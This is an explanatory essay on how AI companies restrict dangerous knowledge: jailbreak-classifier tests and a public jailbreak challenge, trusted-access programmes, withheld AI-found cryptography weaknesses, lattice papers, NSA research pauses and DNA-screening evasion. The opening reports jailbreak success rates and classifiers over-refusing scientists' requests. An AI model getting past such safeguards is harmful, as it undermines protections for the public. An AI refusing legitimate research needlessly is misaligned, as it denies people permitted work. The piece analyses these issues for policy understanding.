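In a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to trick the model, 86 per cent succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. Anthropic then ran a public challenge with eight levels. Four of the 339 participants got through all of them, one with a single trick that worked on every level. An earlier version of the classifiers had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts by 183 people, but it refused too many harmless requests to be usable.

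The improved version needed 23.7 per cent more computing to answer and refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic, an increase small enough to be due to chance. But an average over all users does not show how often scientists are refused. Suppose, as an invented example, that one request in 200 concerns the relevant chemistry or biology, and that all the extra refusals fall on those requests. The classifiers would then block about three-quarters of them, while nearly everyone else would notice nothing. A company that reports only the average could therefore miss a serious problem for the few people who work on defences.

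### Trusted access

Trusted access is meant to solve that problem. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals verify their identity, companies can apply for a whole team, and the model then refuses less of their security work. OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits for defenders, and by April it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. For biology, OpenAI had announced in its August 2025 GPT-5 system card that vetted institutions could apply for a less restricted model.

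These programmes are most helpful to people with a recognised employer. An independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them, and a hobbyist who looks for flaws may not want to hand over identity documents. Approved researchers also work on the company's computers, where the company may be able to see their results before they publish. And vetting can't stop an approved user from misusing the model or losing a password, so the company still has to monitor how people use the model.

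### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

Since late 2026, AI companies have treated new attacks on cryptography as dangerous information too. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of their unreleased models had turned up weaknesses in some widely used internet cryptography. Each company made its discovery separately. Because the flaws are mathematical, programmers can't patch them, and users will have to switch to different algorithms.

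The companies had already told the US government about the discoveries. They did not publicly disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The government had issued two notices on December 2. In one, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In the other, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. A large enough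 quantum computer could break RSA and similar systems, but nobody has built one yet. Post-quantum methods rest on different mathematics, so according to the companies, they also avoid the weaknesses that the AI models found.

Outsiders immediately tried to work out which algorithms were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA had told operators to search for and inferred that the problem was with 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect most web connections (Valsorda 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). The security of these curves, like the secret behind the Dual EC random-number generator, depends on how hard it is to find the number that links two points on a curve. On a good 256-bit curve, the best published method takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

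Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident in interpreting the same list. The NSA's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so Hurst would have expected the same advice without any new attack. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and that people should assume RSA and elliptic curves were affected. His post appears in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

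*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that one common 256-bit curve was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from other people. If a new attack needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, cryptographers would call the curve broken because the attack would be 268 million times faster than the curve is supposed to allow. But a billion computers, each taking a billion steps a second, would still need about 40,000 years. The public doesn't know whether the real attack is closer to this example or to something a government could afford.

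### The lattice papers

Anthropic had published a different set of results only days earlier. On November 30 it released four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of the main post-quantum standards. One of these standards, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a key. In simplified form, it hides a secret s in a set of equations with small random errors e:

b = As + e

A and b are public. Anyone could find s by school algebra if there were no errors, but the usual method magnifies the errors until they swamp the answer. Finding s is equivalent to finding the nearest point on a lattice, a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions. ML-KEM builds A from a repeating pattern to keep its keys short, and mathematicians had long wondered whether an attacker could exploit that structure.

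An Anthropic model found a quantum algorithm that does so for certain structured lattices. The algorithm takes "quasi-polynomial" time, which grows far more slowly than the time needed to try every possibility. With n = 1,024, for example, trying every possibility takes 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, while a quasi-polynomial algorithm that takes n^(log₂ n) steps needs 2¹⁰⁰, which is still far too many for any machine. The other three papers support the security of some kinds of lattice systems.

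Before publishing, Anthropic showed the results to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers. The panel concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the matching standard for signatures. It expected the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (formerly the National Bureau of Standards) assessed the results three days after they appeared and also remained confident in the standards (NIST, 2026).

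Some experts were more worried. Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist, had seen only the main paper's title when he wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson 2026) that cryptographers would probably have to fall back on lattices without the repeating pattern, which need longer keys. Valsorda took some comfort from the result, since the AI companies had evidently been attacking the new standards and this was the best they had found. Both could react because Anthropic had published its work, which also let cryptographers examine the algorithm, try to improve it, and decide for themselves how much to trust ML-KEM.

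The paper's title leaked during the brief period of secrecy before publication. Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers Anthropic had briefed, posted a cryptographic fingerprint of the title so that he could later prove he had known it. Another user, Michael DeBono, had two AI models suggest plausible titles until one matched the fingerprint. Specialists could infer from the title alone what kind of attack to look for.

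### Why Anthropic published one result and withheld another

Neither company has published a rule for deciding what to release. The companies said the withheld findings posed no immediate threat, but Anthropic said much the same about the lattice papers, so that can't have determined which results to release. Prior review doesn't explain the difference either, because the government saw both sets of results before the public heard of them.

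A more likely explanation is that the two attacks need different kinds of computers. The lattice attack requires a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Valsorda thinks the withheld attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA called it a significant threat without mentioning progress in building quantum computers. The two results also affect different amounts of equipment. Engineers are still installing the lattice standards and can adjust them, while the older methods already protect much of the internet.

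The government's wishes may also have mattered. The companies say they consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", but they do not say whether it asked them to withhold anything they would otherwise have published. Aaronson could not see why Anthropic delayed even the lattice papers once rumours were circulating, given that the papers posed no imminent danger.

Treating the two results differently seems reasonable on the public evidence. A working attack on existing systems would immediately help criminals and spies, while a paper about an impossible attack mostly helps cryptographers. The companies could still publish their criteria without revealing anything about the attack. Without published criteria, a researcher who finds the next weakness will have to guess what responsible behaviour is, and a company could keep an embarrassing or valuable result secret by calling it dangerous.

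Anthropic and OpenAI have handled their secret better than IBM and the NSA handled differential cryptanalysis, because they have told everyone to move to something safer while withholding the method. IBM protected its own cipher but gave other designers no warning.

### How much time secrecy can buy

Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses within months of each other, which is limited evidence that others will too. The companies have not said that they found the same weakness. If they found different ones, no one has yet repeated either discovery, but there may be more weaknesses than expected. Their models also learned from much of the same published mathematics, so their success is better evidence of what similar models will find than of what human mathematicians will.

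The best open-weight models are only months behind the best public ones in cybersecurity. The companies used unreleased models, so their lead is longer, but the announcement shortens it because rivals now know that a weakness exists and that AI can find it. The NSA's guidance also suggests where to look. The government could hardly avoid this, because it can't persuade people to replace algorithms without giving them some idea of which ones.

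My guess is that the secret may therefore last about a year. Most organisations will take much longer to replace the old cryptography. The federal deadlines in this table come from an order that President Trump signed in June 2026, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*.

| Systems | Date for finishing the change |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
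| Most important federal systems, key exchange | 2030 |
| Most important federal systems, digital signatures | 2031 |
| All other federal systems | 2035 |

Soghoian reports that NIST will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the old methods. Unless organisations follow it, keeping the weaknesses secret will protect the two companies that found them but leave many others exposed when someone else finds them. The table sets no deadline for a hospital or a small country's tax office, and some of their equipment may not accept new algorithms.

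A rushed, badly planned change could shut down important systems even without an attack. Soghoian fears an upgrade as large as the one before the year 2000, when programmers everywhere had to fix how computers stored dates, but without the years of planning and testing. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) argues that organisations should be able to switch algorithms easily instead of relying on any single one. That would also help if the lattice attack improves.

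Changing algorithms also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted traffic now in the hope of reading it later. If they discover the withheld attack in 2028, a bank that changed its cipher in 2027 will have protected its new messages, but the attackers may be able to read what they recorded in 2026. Forged signatures are a smaller problem in this respect, because a system that has stopped accepting the old kind of signature will reject them. This is a reason to replace key exchange first, as the federal deadlines require.

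### Who can check the claims

Almost nobody outside the two companies and the government can test their claims about the withheld findings. The best outside confirmation comes from Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the discovery "new" and "valid". But his agency is part of GCHQ and learned of the discovery from the NSA, so he is not as independent as a university cryptographer would be.

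Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. An academic who spoke out might lose access to the most important event in the field in decades. NIST, which sets civilian standards, did not name any affected algorithms and seems to have expressed confidence only in the published lattice work. The NSA is therefore the most useful official source of technical information, though many cryptographers distrust it because of cases like Dual EC.

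Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and was using them. The question is fair, because GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret for more than two decades. There is no public evidence that the NSA did. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new is slight evidence against it, but an official might not know what an allied agency had found, or might not be free to say. If the NSA did know, its silence gave everyone else less time to prepare.

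The shortage of facts also caused problems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, describes a week of growing speculation that banks and much of the internet would become vulnerable within days or weeks. The companies' statement calmed some of this speculation, but readers had to take it on trust. The new safeguards on the companies' models make independent checking even harder. A cryptographer who wants to test a 256-bit curve with the best available tool may find that the model refuses to help.

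The arrangement also gives some organisations a practical advantage. Anthropic, OpenAI and the government know exactly what to replace. Cloudflare received a briefing, and eight large technology companies publicly supported the change on December 2. Everyone else has to replace everything that might be affected, or risk relying on Valsorda's inference.

### The reported pause in research

News reports from early December suggest the government wanted to restrict research as well as publication. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and confine future work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report at the time.

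Reuters added on December 6 that Google had nearly halted such work in November and that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Its sources said the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive codebreaking research with AI, let the agency see significant findings first, and limit how well commercial models could find weaknesses in encryption. Faisal (2026) summarises the report in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) compares the effort to "a secret regulatory regime".

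If these reports are right, three companies have given the NSA what universities never gave it in the 1970s. Inman had to negotiate with academics who built their reputations by publishing and could ignore him. Now a handful of companies own the models that can do this work, and they have good reason to cooperate with a government that forced Anthropic to shut off two models in June. The proposed first look also goes further than the voluntary review of the 1980s, in which the NSA saw papers no earlier than the journals did.

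Requiring security clearances would also shrink the field. The United States normally grants them only to its own citizens, and many leading cryptographers are foreign. Belgians designed the current American encryption standard, for example. If a rule kept cryptographers like them from using the best models, the next standard could be less well tested.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing research. In Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose attacks on systems in use, especially when people need time to repair those systems, but she objects to delaying the discoveries themselves. She argues that mathematics doesn't stay within one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate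 research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser in their joint statement. They add that there are also laboratories outside the United States, and that testing models before release gives defenders time to act. These reasons also justify the companies' own business, and they seem somewhat inconsistent with the reported pause, though a company may comply with a request it considers mistaken.

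The best reply to Goldwasser is that a discovery can leak. Nobody can steal an attack that hasn't been found, so a pause may keep it from an adversary for as long as the adversary would need to find it alone. That could justify a pause of a few months if organisations were about to finish replacing their old systems, but most are years away. A pause also stops research on the replacements. Governments are asking the world to rely on ML-KEM, and the lattice papers showed that AI can find weaknesses in the mathematics behind it that people had missed. It is much better to learn of a serious flaw now than after everyone has switched. Goldwasser's distinction therefore seems right for cryptography, where there is a good case for withholding an attack while people replace the systems it affects but a poor one for not looking for attacks.

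### Biology has no replacement algorithm

The case for temporary secrecy in cryptography depends on a date when the secret will no longer matter, such as when banks have changed their ciphers. The human body's response to a virus is harder to change than a cipher. Developing a vaccine takes months at best, and health services then have to make it and give it to billions of people. Instructions for making a dangerous pathogen may therefore never become safe to release, so it makes little sense to withhold them for a few years and then publish them.

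The usual argument for openness is also weaker in biology. Thousands of people can look for mistakes in a published cipher while its users keep their keys secret, but a published recipe for a pathogen has no key that can be kept secret to prevent misuse. Some scientists need to study such details to develop treatments, but they are far fewer than the people who need to trust a cipher.

Not every biological answer from an AI model is dangerous. Models have helped novices a great deal with computer-based tasks, but laboratory work is harder. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks like those involved in working with viruses. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet. The difference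 was well within chance, and the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025, so the result is less reassuring about them. The trial also shows that a lack of practical skill was still a barrier, one that didn't depend on filtering the models' answers.

Even in biology, defenders can fix some weaknesses. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found in computer tests that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software missed many of them. They told the software's makers privately before publishing, as a security researcher would. The updated software caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. The researchers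 then published their general findings and left the sensitive data with an organisation that checks who requests it and why.

Cryptography's lesson about openness also applies to safeguards like these. A company can publish how often its filters fail, how many harmless questions they block and how it chooses trusted users, and it can let independent experts attack the filters. Without such openness, customers may not learn how weak their protection is, as happened with the TEA1 radio cipher. The details of making a pathogen are an exception, because publishing them would help attackers and might give defenders nothing they could fix.

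A permanent restriction has to work well for legitimate researchers, because they can't wait for it to end. If an AI model refuses half of a young virologist's questions and her university isn't on the AI company's approved list, she may choose another subject, as a doctoral student facing Australia's export permits might. If enough people do the same, the restriction will leave the world with fewer of the scientists it needs to develop vaccines.
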